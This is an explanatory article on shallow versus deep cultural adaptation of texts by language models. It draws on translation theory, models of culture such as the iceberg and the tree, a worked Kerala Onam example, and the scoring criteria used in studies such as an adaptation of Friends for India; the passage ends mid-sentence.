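# Shallow and deep cultural adaptation of text by language models, and how it is assessed

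## What is cultural adaptation of a text, and when is it wanted?

Cultural adaptation is the rewriting of a text from one culture (the source culture) to suit readers from another (the target culture) while keeping its purpose. An Indian teacher adapting an American arithmetic problem may change dollars to rupees and baseball to cricket but leave the arithmetic unchanged. Translators, playwrights and advertisers did this long before computers. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do it on request. They often replace names, foods and holidays but keep the original situation and values, which makes the adaptation shallow. In a deep adaptation, the situation, the relationships between people or the values also fit the target culture.

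*Translating Across Cultures* (Singh, Patidar and Vig, 2024) includes a short dialogue between American friends and an Indian version of it, written as an example for language models to follow. Meatball spaghetti becomes sevai, a dish of thin noodles. A restaurant near the White House becomes one near the Red Fort in Delhi, and a gown from last Thanksgiving becomes a kurta from last Diwali. "Hope I score tonight!" becomes "Hope it goes well!", and the speaker and her date shake hands instead of kissing when they meet. The last two changes concern manners, and a list of foreign words would not have included them.

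### Translating, adapting and writing afresh

Plain translation changes a text's language but keeps its cultural references, so a Hindi translation of a story about Thanksgiving is still about Thanksgiving. Adaptation changes those references, with or without changing the language. Writing a new text for a named culture, such as a bedtime story for children in Morocco, differs from both because there is no source text.

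Studies often mix translation and adaptation. In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Suchdev and Lovato (2026) asked three models from 2025 (Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to do both in one step. Their prompt tells the model to act as an elementary school teacher in a given country, translate an English maths problem into the pupils' language and fit it to their culture. A real teacher would probably write a similar prompt. But if the Sicilian version is bad, the cause could be the model's weak Sicilian or its weak knowledge of Sicily. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping both the original and the adapted text in English. They treat adaptation across languages as adaptation within one language plus machine translation. This is a convenient simplification, because jokes and forms of address depend partly on the language itself.

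When a model writes a new text, there is no original against which to count what it kept and what it changed. Suchdev and Lovato describe work by Naous and colleagues (2024) in which models writing for Arab settings introduced references to alcohol. The foreign assumption there came from the model, but in an adaptation it may have come from the source text, so findings about one task apply only loosely to the other.

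Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025) formally define the adaptation task in *DIWALI*. Given a text *x* from a source cultural context *C*ₛ, the model must produce a text *x′* that fits a target context *C*ₜ, preserves the intent of *x*, and is culturally relevant and emotionally resonant for readers in *C*ₜ. Singh and colleagues give much the same definition for a set of dialogues *d*₁ … *d*ₙ. Each adapted dialogue is *f*(*d*ᵢ, *c*), where *f* is the language model and *c* is the prompt that describes the target culture.

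Both definitions depend heavily on the word "intent", but neither specifies what it covers. In an arithmetic problem, the intent is presumably the calculation and its difficulty. In a sitcom scene, it could be the joke, the quarrel or the flirtation, and an adapter may have to choose. Singh and colleagues also required one adapted line for every original line and forbade any change of speaker. These rules protect the original but leave little room to alter what happens in the scene. Peter Newmark, the British translation scholar on whom they draw, called adaptation the freest form of translation, but even adaptation usually keeps the plot, characters and theme. An adaptation deep enough to change what people do, and why, is therefore hard to fit within that definition.

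### Culture-specific items

Most studies begin with culture-specific items, which are words or phrases for things that belong to one culture and that readers elsewhere may not know or may understand differently. Newmark sorted these items into five categories. Singh and colleagues applied the categories to the American sitcom *Friends*. *Translating culture* (2012), an article on English–Spanish translation, illustrates them with examples from Spain.

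| Newmark's category | American example | Spanish example |
|---|---|---|
| Ecology | the Grand Canyon | *poniente*, a west wind |
| Material culture | a meatball sub | *buñuelos*, fritters |
| Social culture (work and leisure) | Thanksgiving | *oposiciones*, competitive exams for public posts |
| Organizations, customs and ideas | FICA, a payroll tax | the *PROP*, a public information office |
| Gestures and habits | jazz hands | a drink after Mass |

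For their study, Singh and colleagues added slang and figures of speech, offensive content, taboo subjects and humour. Three Indian annotators marked 3,192 occurrences of culture-specific items in 1,110 dialogues from the series, discussing disagreements until they reached a consensus. The team left out pizza and chocolate because they are common in India, although they came from abroad. Sushi and tacos are half familiar there, and rodeo and Thanksgiving are largely unknown. An item is therefore culture-specific relative to a particular pair of cultures, so a list compiled for Indian readers will not work for Mexican readers.

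Newmark's categories are rough. Franzoni de Moldavsky (2000), in *Choose a Text, Translate It into Your Language*, translated two paragraphs of David Lodge's novel *Nice Work* for readers in Buenos Aires and tried to classify about thirty items in them. Only the makes of car and the drivers' gestures fit clearly into one category. A traffic jam, for instance, could be material culture (transport) or social culture. The phrase "wasn't quite new", describing the hero's Jaguar, did not look cultural until it had to be translated, because the natural Argentine phrase for a new car is a "zero kilometre" one. Newmark, by contrast, had thought most cultural items easy to detect. His categories also sort items by subject and don't show how deep in a culture each one lies.

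### Seven things to do with an item

In a 2003 article on translations of *Harry Potter*, Eirlys Davies distinguished seven strategies for handling such items, and several studies of language models have used her list or a similar one. *Translating culture* gives Spanish renderings of "Taste this Christmas pudding", addressed to a reader in Spain, that show how four of the strategies differ. The other three, addition, transformation and creation, need separate examples.

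| Strategy | What the translator does | Result, in English |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | keeps the item | Taste this Christmas pudding |
| Addition | keeps it and explains it | Taste this Christmas pudding, an English dessert of dried fruit and brandy |
| Omission | drops it | Taste this |
| Globalization | uses a more general word | Taste this sweet |
| Localization | uses a local counterpart | Taste this *turrón* (the nougat of a Spanish Christmas) |
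| Transformation | uses another item that is no real counterpart | Taste this paella |
| Creation | puts in an item where the source had none | "Taste this" becomes "Taste this *turrón*" |

The line between localization and transformation depends on how close a counterpart has to be. Singh and colleagues use a model judge, a language model that labels and scores the edits. They instruct it to count replacing Mentos with paan (a betel-leaf chew) as localization and replacing them with namkeen (a savoury snack) as transformation, though reasonable people could disagree. Suchdev and Lovato instead use five labels (preserved, localized, generalized, type changed, missing) and apply "localized" to any locally familiar replacement, without judging whether it is appropriate.

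All these strategies act on one item at a time. A translator could localize every item in a story about a girl who leaves home at eighteen to live alone without changing that plot.

### Should the text move, or the reader?

The dispute over whether to adapt at all is much older. *Schleiermacher and the Problem of Blendlinge* (Pym, 1995) records that the German theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher lectured on translation to the Royal Academy of Science in Berlin on 24 June 1813. In *On the Different Methods of Translating*, Schleiermacher saw only two paths for a translator, who could leave the writer in peace and move the reader towards the writer, or leave the reader in peace and move the writer towards the reader. He thought a translator had to keep to one of them, because a mixture would probably fail to bring writer and reader together. What people now call cultural adaptation resembles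 what he called imitation, which he placed outside translation. An imitation allows for differences of language, morals and education, and is meant to have the same effect on its readers that the original had on its own, but it is no longer the same work. Schleiermacher thought free imitations were useful for a public that had yet to develop a taste for foreign books.

The American translator and theorist Lawrence Venuti gave the two paths their current names. Domestication renders the text in fluent, familiar prose, while foreignization keeps its strangeness noticeable. Munday (2016), in *Introducing Translation Studies*, sets out Venuti's case against domestication, which he saw as dominant in British and American publishing and described as "an ethnocentric reduction of the foreign text to receiving cultural values". When Venuti translated the nineteenth-century Italian novelist Tarchetti,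 he used foreignization. He followed the Italian syntax closely, wrote "sojourn" for *soggiorno*, and mixed archaisms with modern American slang so that readers would notice the translator. Some reviewers liked the result and others attacked it for not reading smoothly. Venuti conceded that foreignization also domesticates to a degree, since any translator writes for a receiving culture. Munday therefore presents the two as ends of a continuum, whereas Schleiermacher had seen a choice between two separate paths.

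Venuti's complaint doesn't quite fit the recent experiments. He worried about a powerful English-speaking culture absorbing weaker ones, whereas Singh and colleagues, and Sahoo and colleagues, adapt American texts for India. A shallow adaptation still depicts American life, but its fluent prose and Indian names hide this from the Indian reader. Keeping the text openly American might then be more honest, at least where the reader has some reason to learn about America.

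According to skopos theory, which the German scholar Hans Vermeer founded in 1978, the purpose of the new text (*skopos* is Greek for purpose) determines how the translator should proceed. The new text must also make sense to its readers given what they know and keep some relationship to the source, though Schäffner's *Skopos theory* explains that these two rules rank below the first. The purpose may be to adapt the text to the target culture or to acquaint readers with the source culture, and no source text has a single correct translation. Critics reply that this stretches the word "translation" too far. Werner Koller holds that the source text remains the standard whatever the purpose, and Newmark objected that functionalist approaches like this one sacrifice richness of meaning to the message. Literary works are the hardest case, because their style matters so much and fixing one purpose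 may narrow what readers can find in the text.

Much of that quarrel is about what counts as translation, which we can set aside when discussing cultural adaptation. In practice, it may be right to change an item in one text and wrong to change the same item in another. Dollars can become rupees in a subtraction exercise without loss, but they should stay dollars in a question about American history. Franzoni de Moldavsky kept Lodge's street names and Jaguars, reasoning that someone who buys a British novel is interested in Britain. For legal and medical texts, Singh and colleagues put factual accuracy first. If a prompt contains only "adapt this for India", the model has to infer the purpose.

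### Who uses models for this

More is known about teachers than about other users. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found in its 2024 survey of teachers that 36% on average had used AI in their work. In Korea the share was 43%, and the most common use there was generating lesson plans or activities. *Using Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of the same survey by Education International, the federation of teachers' unions, gives an average of about 41% and reports that 52% of teachers believe AI can help them adapt materials to pupils of different abilities. These figures cover all uses of AI, of which cultural adaptation is probably a small part.

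India has gone furthest towards doing such work in bulk, though mainly as translation. Suchdev and Lovato cite a 2026 government release saying that the national schoolbook council has used AI to translate Grade 1 and 2 textbooks into 22 Indian languages. Khan Academy's GPT-4 assistant, Khanmigo, became free to Indian teachers in Hindi in 2024. The council that oversees technical colleges has its own model, which its chairman says translates a book in about ten minutes with around 80% accuracy, after which experts correct it. The Free Press Journal's *AICTE To Roll Out Engineering Textbooks In 12 Indian Languages* gives December 2026 as the target date. Translation alone is probably enough for an engineering textbook, but a lack of adaptation would be noticeable in a reader for six-year-olds, which is full of families, meals and festivals.

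Singh and colleagues also list subtitles and dubbing, literary works, advertising and staff training among the applications, but give no figures for any of them. Public figures on how much subtitling or publishing work models now do are hard to find.

### A country in place of a culture

Researchers who test cultural adaptation have to tell the model which culture they mean, and they usually name a country. Sahoo and colleagues explain that culture is hard to define, so the field relies on measurable proxies such as region, language, religion or food habits. A country is a convenient proxy because its name fits into a prompt, it usually has one currency and a school system, and raters from it are easy to identify. Singh and colleagues add that many items are familiar across India despite its subcultures, and that much adaptation is meant for a national audience. They also acknowledge that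 using a country as the proxy lets the popular parts of a culture crowd out the local ones.

*DIWALI* goes further than most by collecting 8,817 culture-specific items from all 36 Indian states and union territories. But it groups the items of the Bodo and the Rabha, who have their own customs and languages, under the state of Assam. The five people who rated the adaptations came from different parts of the country and had each lived there for over twenty years, but they were told to judge cultural relevance for "Country: India". A rater from Kerala could therefore give the top score to a scene that no family in Kerala would recognise as its own.

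Religious differences are lost in the same way. The example dialogue by Singh and colleagues changes Thanksgiving to Diwali, which suits many Indians, but Muslim and Christian households have other main festivals. Languages can also span several countries. Bengali is spoken in both India and Bangladesh, and Suchdev and Lovato found that models priced goods in Bangladeshi taka for Bengali-speaking pupils in India, even though the prompt had named the country.

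## What makes an adaptation shallow or deep?

In slides for a talk on their study, Suchdev and Lovato show an American arithmetic problem in which Sarah buys three apples at a farmers' market for $2 each. In the Italian version, Sofia buys them at the *mercato* for €2 each. They then ask whether these changes are enough. The answer depends on what else in the problem counts as culture, and on how much of it has to fit the reader. Anthropologists, teachers, health researchers and computer scientists have all tried to define what is deeper than names and currency. They disagree even about whether depth belongs to a culture, the causes of a behaviour, a model or a story.

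### Icebergs and trees

The best-known picture of cultural depth is an iceberg, with food and dress above the water and values far below it. Katan (2009), in the *Companion to Translation Studies*, credits the American anthropologist Edward T. Hall with popularising it. But Hall (1959), in *The Silent Language*, mentions the iceberg only as the usual illustration of an older theory that divided culture into a visible and a hidden level and soon proved inadequate. Hall instead proposed three modes of behaviour, which he illustrated with skiing. Skiing was formal culture in Grand Lake, Colorado, where everybody skied in winter and nobody questioned it. It was informal culture for weekend skiers from Denver, who skied for fun and could teach a beginner only by saying "Watch me". It was technical culture for experts who had broken down films of Alpine skiers into separate movements and could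 explain the skill to almost anyone. People learn the formal by correction, the informal by imitation and the technical by explanation.

Katan arranges these modes by depth in the iceberg. Technical culture is at the top and covers whatever a reader could look up, such as dishes, institutions and place names. Formal culture, just under the waterline, is what people find normal or appropriate. Informal culture, at the bottom, consists of values and beliefs that nobody questions. The ranking by depth is Katan's, and it changes Hall's meaning somewhat. Hall put taboos under formal culture, and his examples of informal culture include knowing when to call someone by their first name, which is not a core value.

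It is still useful because the translator has a different job at each level. At the top, the translator helps the reader identify things. The French translator of *Harry Potter*, for example, turned "Dundee" into "the east coast of Scotland". One level down, a text can go wrong even when every word is clear. In 1996 a Pakistani clothing firm that hoped to supply an Italian fashion house opened its fax by recalling that the house had cancelled an earlier order for about 20,000 blouses. An English letter of introduction doesn't normally start with a grievance, so a translator would have to change the order and tone. At the bottom, readers judge character. In a story by Italo Calvino, a well-mannered woman walks into a bar and says, literally, "A concentrated, double, very hot." Italian readers notice nothing odd, but English readers are likely to think her rude. Katan has her *ask* for an espresso,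 which lets the reader assume she is polite. The translation succeeds at this level if English readers form roughly the same opinion of her as Italian readers do.

Teachers are more likely to know a picture of culture as a tree. *Educational Ecosystem Culture Tree* (Wells, 2024), a worksheet based on the work of the American educator Zaretta Hammond, draws her three levels of culture as leaves, trunk and roots. In *Culturally Responsive Teaching and the Brain*, Hammond (2015) describes surface culture as food, dress, music and holidays. Shallow culture is the unspoken rules of everyday dealings, such as courtesy, attitudes to elders and eye contact. Deep culture is worldview, including ideas of good and bad and whether people should compete or cooperate.

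Hammond's terms can be confusing because her "shallow culture" is the middle level. A shallow adaptation, in the usual sense, changes only what she calls *surface* culture. An adaptation that got the treatment of elders right, which is part of her middle level, would already be fairly deep.

Hammond also ranks the levels by how strongly people feel about them. Changes at the surface cause little anxiety, breaking the rules of the middle level causes mistrust, and challenges to deep culture cause culture shock. If this carries over to reading, the wrong dish should bother a reader much less than a rude grandchild. The borders between the levels are vague, though. Wells counts styles of talking among the leaves, while Suchdev and Lovato put conversational patterns in the trunk. Hammond judges a lesson by whether it connects new material to what pupils already know, and names alone rarely do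 that. Suchdev and Lovato cite the American mathematics teachers' council, which likewise warns teachers not to stop at pupils' names, foods and festivities.

### What drives a behaviour, and how a model behaves

In public health, the depth of an adaptation depends on what a programme is trying to change. Resnicow and colleagues (1999), in *Cultural sensitivity in public health*, distinguish surface structure from deep structure. Surface structure matches materials to visible features of the audience, using familiar people, places, music, food and clothing. Deep structure covers the cultural, social, historical, environmental and psychological forces that influence the behaviour in question. They expect surface structure to make people accept a message and deep structure to make it matter to them. *Iterative Adaptation of a Maternal Nutrition Videos mHealth Intervention Across Countries*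 describes changes to the food, climate and communities on screen, and acknowledges that a deep version would also have had to fit family structures, household economics and gender roles.

Unlike the iceberg and the tree, this account identifies which parts of a culture the adapter should study. Someone adapting a video on diet, for example, needs to know who decides what the household buys but can probably ignore funeral customs. But the account is hard to apply. *Adapting evidence-informed complex population health interventions for new contexts*, a review of published guidance, calls the distinction rather theoretical and found no guidance paper with a specific method for using it.

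Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2024) applied the distinction to language models in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (natural language processing). For them, a model with surface adaptation uses a culture's language and can explain its customs when asked. A deeply adapted model would behave like a member of the culture without being asked about it, for instance in the decisions it makes. A model can have surface adaptation without deep adaptation. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) tested six open models in simulated interactions with five cultures, and some of the smaller ones worked out a norm but did not follow it.

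Resnicow and colleagues describe messages, while Liu and colleagues describe models. The difference matters when judging a text, because a deeply adapted model could still write a shallow adaptation if the user asked only for new names. A careful local editor could also get a deep adaptation from a model that knows little by giving it detailed instructions. Liu and colleagues surveyed 127 publications and found none that measured the depth of an adaptation.

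### What a text is about, and what happens in it

Two further accounts apply to texts more directly. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022) lists four ways cultures differ, without ranking them by depth. The first is linguistic form. For example, Polish speakers can offer help with an imperative, but English speakers would find that rude and ask a question instead. The second is common ground, the concepts and knowledge that a writer can take for granted, such as how and why people hold a wedding. The third is aboutness, or what people care to talk about. The fourth is objectives and values, or what people strive for and consider good.

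Aboutness, or what a text is about, is the most useful addition because none of the layered accounts has a clear place for it. Researchers often use beer reviews to test programs that detect opinions. Such a review means little to people who have no beer, and it may offend where religion forbids alcohol. Replacing the brand with a local one or making the reviewer more polite wouldn't help. The adapter would have to write a different review, about something else.

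In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026) distinguish templated from holistic localization. In templated localization, the writer puts cultural markers, such as typical names and places, into a generic story. In holistic localization, the culture also shapes the plot, setting, themes and values. They illustrate both with stories about honesty. In the templated pair, Mark in Chicago and Biren in Bangalore each buy a snack after practice (baseball for Mark, cricket for Biren), get too much change and go back to return it. In the holistic pair, Mark returns a five-dollar bill to a bagel shop in Pittsburgh, while Biren, a tired auto-rickshaw driver in Mumbai, makes a U-turn to return a passenger's bag.

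The second Biren is in a more Indian story, but the value is the same. Both men find that they have something that isn't theirs, and both take it back. The example shows a change of plot and setting, but not what a change of values would look like. It also starts from a topic rather than a source text. If Biren's story were an adaptation of Mark's, it would have lost the shop, the cashier and the money.

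### One scene at three depths

A constructed example illustrates these differences. The source is a short American scene, and the adaptations are for readers in Kerala, a state in south-west India whose harvest festival is Onam.

> Emily flies home to Ohio for Thanksgiving. Her father carves the turkey, and before anyone eats, each person at the table names one thing they are thankful for. Emily is thankful for her new job in Seattle. She has already signed a lease. Her mother puts down her fork. "Well, it's your life, honey," she says. "We're proud of you."

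The first adaptation changes only names and food.

> Lakshmi flies home to Kochi for Onam. Her father carves the chicken, and before anyone eats, each person at the table names one thing they are thankful for. Lakshmi is thankful for her new job in Bengaluru. She has already signed a lease. Her mother puts down her fork. "Well, it's your life, dear," she says. "We're proud of you."

This version keeps every line of the original and uses names a reader in Kochi will know, but it gets the festival wrong. The Onam feast is vegetarian in most homes, and people don't take turns giving thanks. They eat by hand from banana leaves, so the fork is also left over from the American setting. The title of Suchdev and Lovato's study, which mentions Easter eggs at Eid, refers to the same kind of mistake.

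The second adaptation keeps the event and its activities together.

> Lakshmi comes home to Kochi the day before Onam. In the morning she and her cousins lay a carpet of flowers at the door, and her grandmother hands out new clothes. The family sits in a row before banana leaves. When the payasam, a sweet pudding, is served, Lakshmi says she has a new job in Bengaluru and has already signed a lease. Her mother stops eating. "Well, it's your life," she says. "We're proud of you."

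Now the reader can picture the day, but the story loses the round of thanks. In the original, Emily used it to present her departure as a blessing, so her parents could hardly object. Lakshmi just announces hers. The ending still assumes that a grown daughter decides alone and that good parents accept her decision. Some families in Kerala live like that, but in others "it's your life" might sound like a mother giving up on her child.

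In the third adaptation, the relations, the obligations and what is at stake change too.

> Lakshmi has not yet answered the company in Bengaluru. Her brother works in Dubai, and since her grandmother's fall somebody has to be at home. She tells her aunt on the eve of Onam, while they grate coconut, because her aunt will know how to raise it with her father. At the feast he says nothing about it. When the payasam comes round, he gives Lakshmi a second helping and asks his sister whether her daughter, who starts college in Kochi next month, would like a room in the house.

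The question is now whether Lakshmi can go without leaving her grandmother alone, and her father consents by solving that problem. A daughter still leaves home with her family's consent, but nobody says that her life is her own, which may have been the point of the American scene. A reader in Kochi could also find this version old-fashioned or even insulting, because plenty of young women from Kerala take jobs in Bengaluru without sending an aunt to their father. The deeper an adaptation goes, the more it assumes about how people live, and the more it needs checking by a cultural insider, someone with lived experience of the place.

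Depth also depends little on the number of local details. The third version would be just as deep if it took place on an ordinary Sunday, with no flowers or payasam.

The accounts disagree most about the second version:

| Account | Is the second version deep enough? |
|---|---|
| Katan | No. The customs fit, but the belief about whose decision it is remains American. |
| Hammond | Partly. The holiday is right and the grandmother has her role, but the worldview is unchanged. |
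| Resnicow and colleagues | It depends on the purpose. In a campaign about young women working away from home, the family duties that hold some of them back would be missing. |
| Liu and colleagues | The text alone can't settle it, because their question is how the model behaves unprompted. |
| Hershcovich and colleagues | On common ground, yes. On aboutness, probably, since leaving home matters in Kerala too. On values, doubtful. |
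| Bhatt and colleagues | Mostly no. Without the festival, the American plot and theme are still there. |

### When changing only the items is right

One objection is that deeper adaptation is not always better. Bhatt and colleagues themselves accept that templated localization may be the right choice when the aim is to preserve the content and make it easier to relate to. *Systemic Intervention Through Relational Savoring*, a paper on therapy for Asian American families, also allows that surface changes may sometimes be enough.

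Arithmetic word problems are the clearest case of shallow adaptation. People buy fruit in both Ohio and Kochi, so an adapter can change only the names and the money, though even this takes some care. Two rupees is far too little for an apple, but if three apples are thirty rupees each, the pupil has to multiply 3 by 30 instead of 3 by 2. Replacing the apples with toffees at two rupees each keeps the calculation the same and the price realistic.

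The situation may matter even in arithmetic. Suchdev and Lovato cite a 1985 study of child street vendors in Recife, Brazil, who got 98% of their sums right when selling in the street but 37% when they met the same problems on paper at school. The study compared real sales with a written test, so it doesn't show that a local setting in a written problem would close the gap.

With stories, the objection is about fidelity to the original. Singh and colleagues required their models to write one adapted line for each original line, and the third Lakshmi breaks this rule. Schleiermacher would have called it an imitation. The translation scholar Juliane House, whom Katan cites, would adapt tourist booklets and computer manuals to the reader's culture, but she warns against doing this to literature because the form of the original has value in itself. An editor who commissions an adaptation of a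 novel can reasonably object to receiving a new novel.

Staying shallow doesn't guarantee fidelity either. Singh and colleagues found that the open models they tested localized items to a significant extent, but often left the dialogue incoherent and lost its original message. In the first Lakshmi version, for example, nearly every word survives, but the round of thanks, which made sense of Emily's news, is now puzzling. Depth and content preservation are therefore separate measures, and a text can do badly on both.

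Adaptation also poses a moral difficulty, because language technology should respect a culture's values but avoid reinforcing attitudes that hurt some of its members, as Hershcovich and colleagues point out. If the father in the third version forbade Lakshmi to go, the story would fit some households, but a publisher might still not want to print it for schoolgirls. Hershcovich and colleagues offer no simple solution. They advise working with members of the culture, who can best judge what to challenge. This advice is sensible, but it gives little guidance when the members disagree, as a father and daughter in Kochi might.

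The objection succeeds against anyone who treats depth as a score to maximize. But "shallow" can simply describe where the changes stop, and it becomes a criticism only when the purpose of the adaptation required deeper changes. The apple problem needs none, because nothing beneath its surface is particularly American. Nearly everything beneath the surface of Emily's scene is, so the adapter has to decide whether readers should recognise their own families or learn about someone else's.

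### Is culture made of layers at all?

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, object to treating culture as a collection of facts, and their objection applies to layers of facts as much as to lists. They draw on a branch of linguistics that studies culture as something people do together and argue over. In one of their examples, two Latina girls from rival gangs meet at a high school. One speaks to the other in Spanish and is told, in English, that her Spanish isn't good enough. By fighting over who has a claim to Spanish, the girls strengthen the link between Spanish and being Mexican. An entry such as "Mexican Americans speak Spanish" would include none of this.

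Some researchers collect cultural facts from online discussion, in the form "in this group, people widely accept this belief". Zhou and colleagues' sharpest argument is that these collections mostly contain stereotypes and leave out whatever nobody remarks on. They distinguish two things that such a sentence might record. Saying "pop" for a fizzy drink marks a speaker as coming from the American Midwest. The common knowledge that Midwesterners say "pop" is a further piece of culture, and this is what people discuss online. The linguist William Labov defined a stereotype as a form that people comment on in this way. The collections can also be out of date. The popular image of people from Pittsburgh goes back to the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in health care or higher education.

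If this is right, it is a particular problem for deep adaptation, because the bottom of Katan's iceberg consists of things that people don't put into words. A list of cultural facts will therefore be thinnest where the adapter needs it most. A model that had picked up "Indian families decide together" from such a list could produce something like the third Lakshmi without having learned when that norm applies. But models also learn from novels and letters, in which people follow norms without commenting on them, so the argument is stronger against fact lists than against models.

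Researchers know about the problem. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 57 papers on culture from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36% used nationality as a stand-in for culture, while 12% acknowledged that their data could not capture change. *Don't Box Me In* (2026) criticizes adaptation methods for still typically treating culture as a static attribute. Katan reports a similar objection from sociologists, who hold that nobody belongs to just one culture and that ready-made categories hide differences in power. He replies that such categories are meant to help people see beyond their own point of view, and that stereotyping misuses them. On that reading, the iceberg is a set of questions for the adapter, and the answers can differ between families in Kochi.

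Zhou and colleagues also give a more practical reply to their own objection. They doubt that anyone can yet build a system with general cultural competence, and propose aiming instead for localization, which means fitting a particular application to a named audience. A recipe app, for example, could suggest substitute ingredients. For a health chatbot, it may be more useful to group users by how much they know about medicine than by nationality. Similarly, "adapt this for India" has no good answer, but "adapt this for sixteen-year-olds in Kochi who are reading about leaving home" might have several. Even a named audience's norms change, and the third Lakshmi could seem dated in ten years, so any judgement of depth applies to particular readers at a particular time.

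### A test for shallowness

Two readings of the adapted text can be enough for a workable test, once the readers and the purpose are known. The test should not depend on how many layers culture has, since the accounts disagree about that.

1. Read the text as it stands, and ask whether the things in it belong together. Do people do these things at this festival, in this kind of school, with this kind of money?
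2. Replace every cultural marker with a neutral word, such as "a woman", "a city" or "a feast", and read what is left: what people do and why, what they owe one another and what they stand to lose. Ask a cultural insider whether this would make sense, and matter, to the intended readers.

An adaptation is shallow if what is left after removing the cultural markers still depends on the source culture. It is also bad if its purpose required that part to fit the target culture. The apple problem passes both readings. The first Lakshmi fails immediately because of the carving and the round of thanks. The second passes the first reading but, for many families in Kerala, fails the second. The third passes if readers in Kochi say it does. An assessor should ask more than one of them, because a stereotype can also survive the removal of every name and dish. Bhatt and colleagues automate the removal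 of markers, but they then use a program to compare the remaining stories with one another rather than asking readers whether the stories are believable.

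## By what criteria is an adaptation scored?

Researchers usually have a person or a model score an adapted text on several criteria. They rarely remove its names and dishes and ask a cultural insider about what is left. Three of the most common criteria come from research on style transfer, the task of changing one attribute of a text, such as its mood, while keeping the rest. In *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019) studied programs that turned negative customer reviews into positive ones, and the reverse. They measured how much the style had changed, how much of the content had survived, and whether the result sounded like something a person had written. A program needs to score well on all three, because one that returns a review almost unchanged does well on content and naturalness but hasn't changed the style.

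Mir and colleagues had to make the simplifying assumption that some words carry style and others carry content. In "What a nice café", "nice" is style and "café" is content, so only "nice" should change. When they hid the style words, raters agreed more about how much content had survived. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.17 to 0.30. Culture is harder to separate from content in this way. An adapter would want to replace Thanksgiving in Emily's scene, but the holiday is also why she is at the table, and she uses its round of thanks to break her news.

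### What would a shallow adaptation score?

Singh and colleagues note that cultural adaptation resembles style transfer. They score whole dialogues for localization, naturalness, content preservation, offensiveness and stereotyping. Other studies also score cultural relevance, whether the adaptation keeps the original's core cultural elements, or its effect on the reader. Two of the Lakshmi scenes are useful test cases. One changes only the names and the food, so the family still takes turns giving thanks, now over a carved chicken. The other describes a believable Onam but keeps the American parents. Their likely scores are as follows.

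| Criterion | What earns a good mark | New names and food | Believable Onam, American parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent of localization | Local references, language and social norms | Middling | High |
| Cultural relevance | The text suits readers in the country | Middling | High |
| Naturalness | The changes fit together and don't look forced | Low, if the rater knows Onam | High |
| Content preservation | Message, humour and emotion survive | Fairly high | Fairly high |
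| Offensiveness | Nothing disrespectful to the culture | Good, unless the chicken offends | Good |
| Stereotyping | No clichés about the culture | Good | Good |
| Retention of core elements | Something of the source culture remains | Fair, because of the round of thanks | Low |
| Effect on the reader | Readers respond much as the original's readers did | Low | Doubtful |

As worded, the localization criterion should be harder to pass, because Singh and colleagues reserve the top mark for "a deep understanding of Indian cultural nuances, language, and social norms". But they define a low mark by the foreign items that remain, and counting those is much easier than judging depth. A scene full of banana leaves and payasam has no foreign items left, so it could avoid a low mark without showing deep understanding.

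Sahoo and colleagues turn the counting into a formula. If a model has replaced *N* items in a text, then

Adaptation score = (1/*N*) Σ *I*(*w*)

where *I*(*w*) is 1 if the new item *w* matches an entry in a list of Indian items, exactly or closely, and 0 if it doesn't. In their example, muffins, Christmas and beer become paratha (a flatbread), Diwali and ginseng. The first two are on the list, so the score is 2/3. A shallow adaptation can get full marks, because a listed item counts wherever it stands in the story. A model that replaces a single item and chooses well also gets 1. And the score depends heavily on the list. For Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from 2024, 48% of the replacements in one set of arithmetic problems exactly matched an entry in *DIWALI*, but under 1% matched one in an older and much shorter list.

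Sahoo and colleagues also use scores from 0 to 5 for cultural relevance, fluency and mathematical integrity (whether the problem still works as arithmetic). Their task definition also requires the text to be emotionally resonant, but none of the scores covers that. Scoring relevance or fit relies heavily on the rater's judgment. In *Beyond Translation* (2026), a study of memes rewritten between Chinese and American culture, the average score for cultural fit ranged from 3.39 to 4.57 out of 5, depending on who gave it.

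Naturalness is the best of the usual criteria at catching careless swaps. In one *Friends* scene, Monica asks a man who is struggling to speak whether he wants to "spell it out with noodles". Llama-3 70B replaced the noodles with gulab jamun, a round sweet in syrup, which nobody could spell with. A rater who pictures the scene will mark this down. But naturalness is no further help once the objects belong together, as they do in the believable Onam, because a line like the mother's "it's your life" still reads smoothly.

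Offensiveness and stereotyping are the easiest criteria to satisfy. An American dialogue that a model returned unchanged would probably get the best possible score on both, since it contains no Indians. The stereotypes that Singh and colleagues list for the judge are also crude, such as that all Indians are vegetarian, love Bollywood or work in IT support. A subtler generalization, such as "Indian families decide together", isn't on the list, so the judge could miss it.

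Effect on the reader is the most demanding criterion. *Beyond Literal Translation* (2026) introduces it as "cultural effectiveness" for English translations of Chinese social media posts. A translation is effective if readers grasp what the writer meant and have a comparable emotional response. Experts score each translation from 0 to 3. Gemini 3 did best of the 15 models tested, with the top score on 38.3% of 1,002 posts. The adaptation with the believable Onam does well on localization, but it fails on this criterion if a reader in Kochi hears the mother's words as giving up on her daughter. The paper's published examples are simpler and mostly concern phrasing, such as writing "The vibes are immaculate" instead of saying literally that somebody has "pulled full" the "atmosphere feeling".

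The raters in *Be My Cheese?* (2026) are closer to real readers. They imagine receiving a translated marketing email and rate how well it suits local traditions and norms and how faithful it is to the original's content and tone. The lowest mark is for an email that would leave them disappointed, confused or offended. This is a sensible way to judge advertising, because advertisers care how customers react. But while raters can judge the translation's cultural fit from experience, they can judge its fidelity only by comparing it with the English email, which most recipients never see.

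### Adapting *Friends* for India

The test by Singh and colleagues is dated, since it used models from 2023 and 2024, but it shows how the criteria work together. Its 1,110 dialogues contain 11,812 lines. Annotators graded each culture-specific item from 1 to 3 by how foreign it is in India, and the analysis covers only levels 2 and 3.

Three open models, Llama-2 70B, Llama-3 8B and Llama-3 70B, then adapted every dialogue. The simplest measure of what they did is

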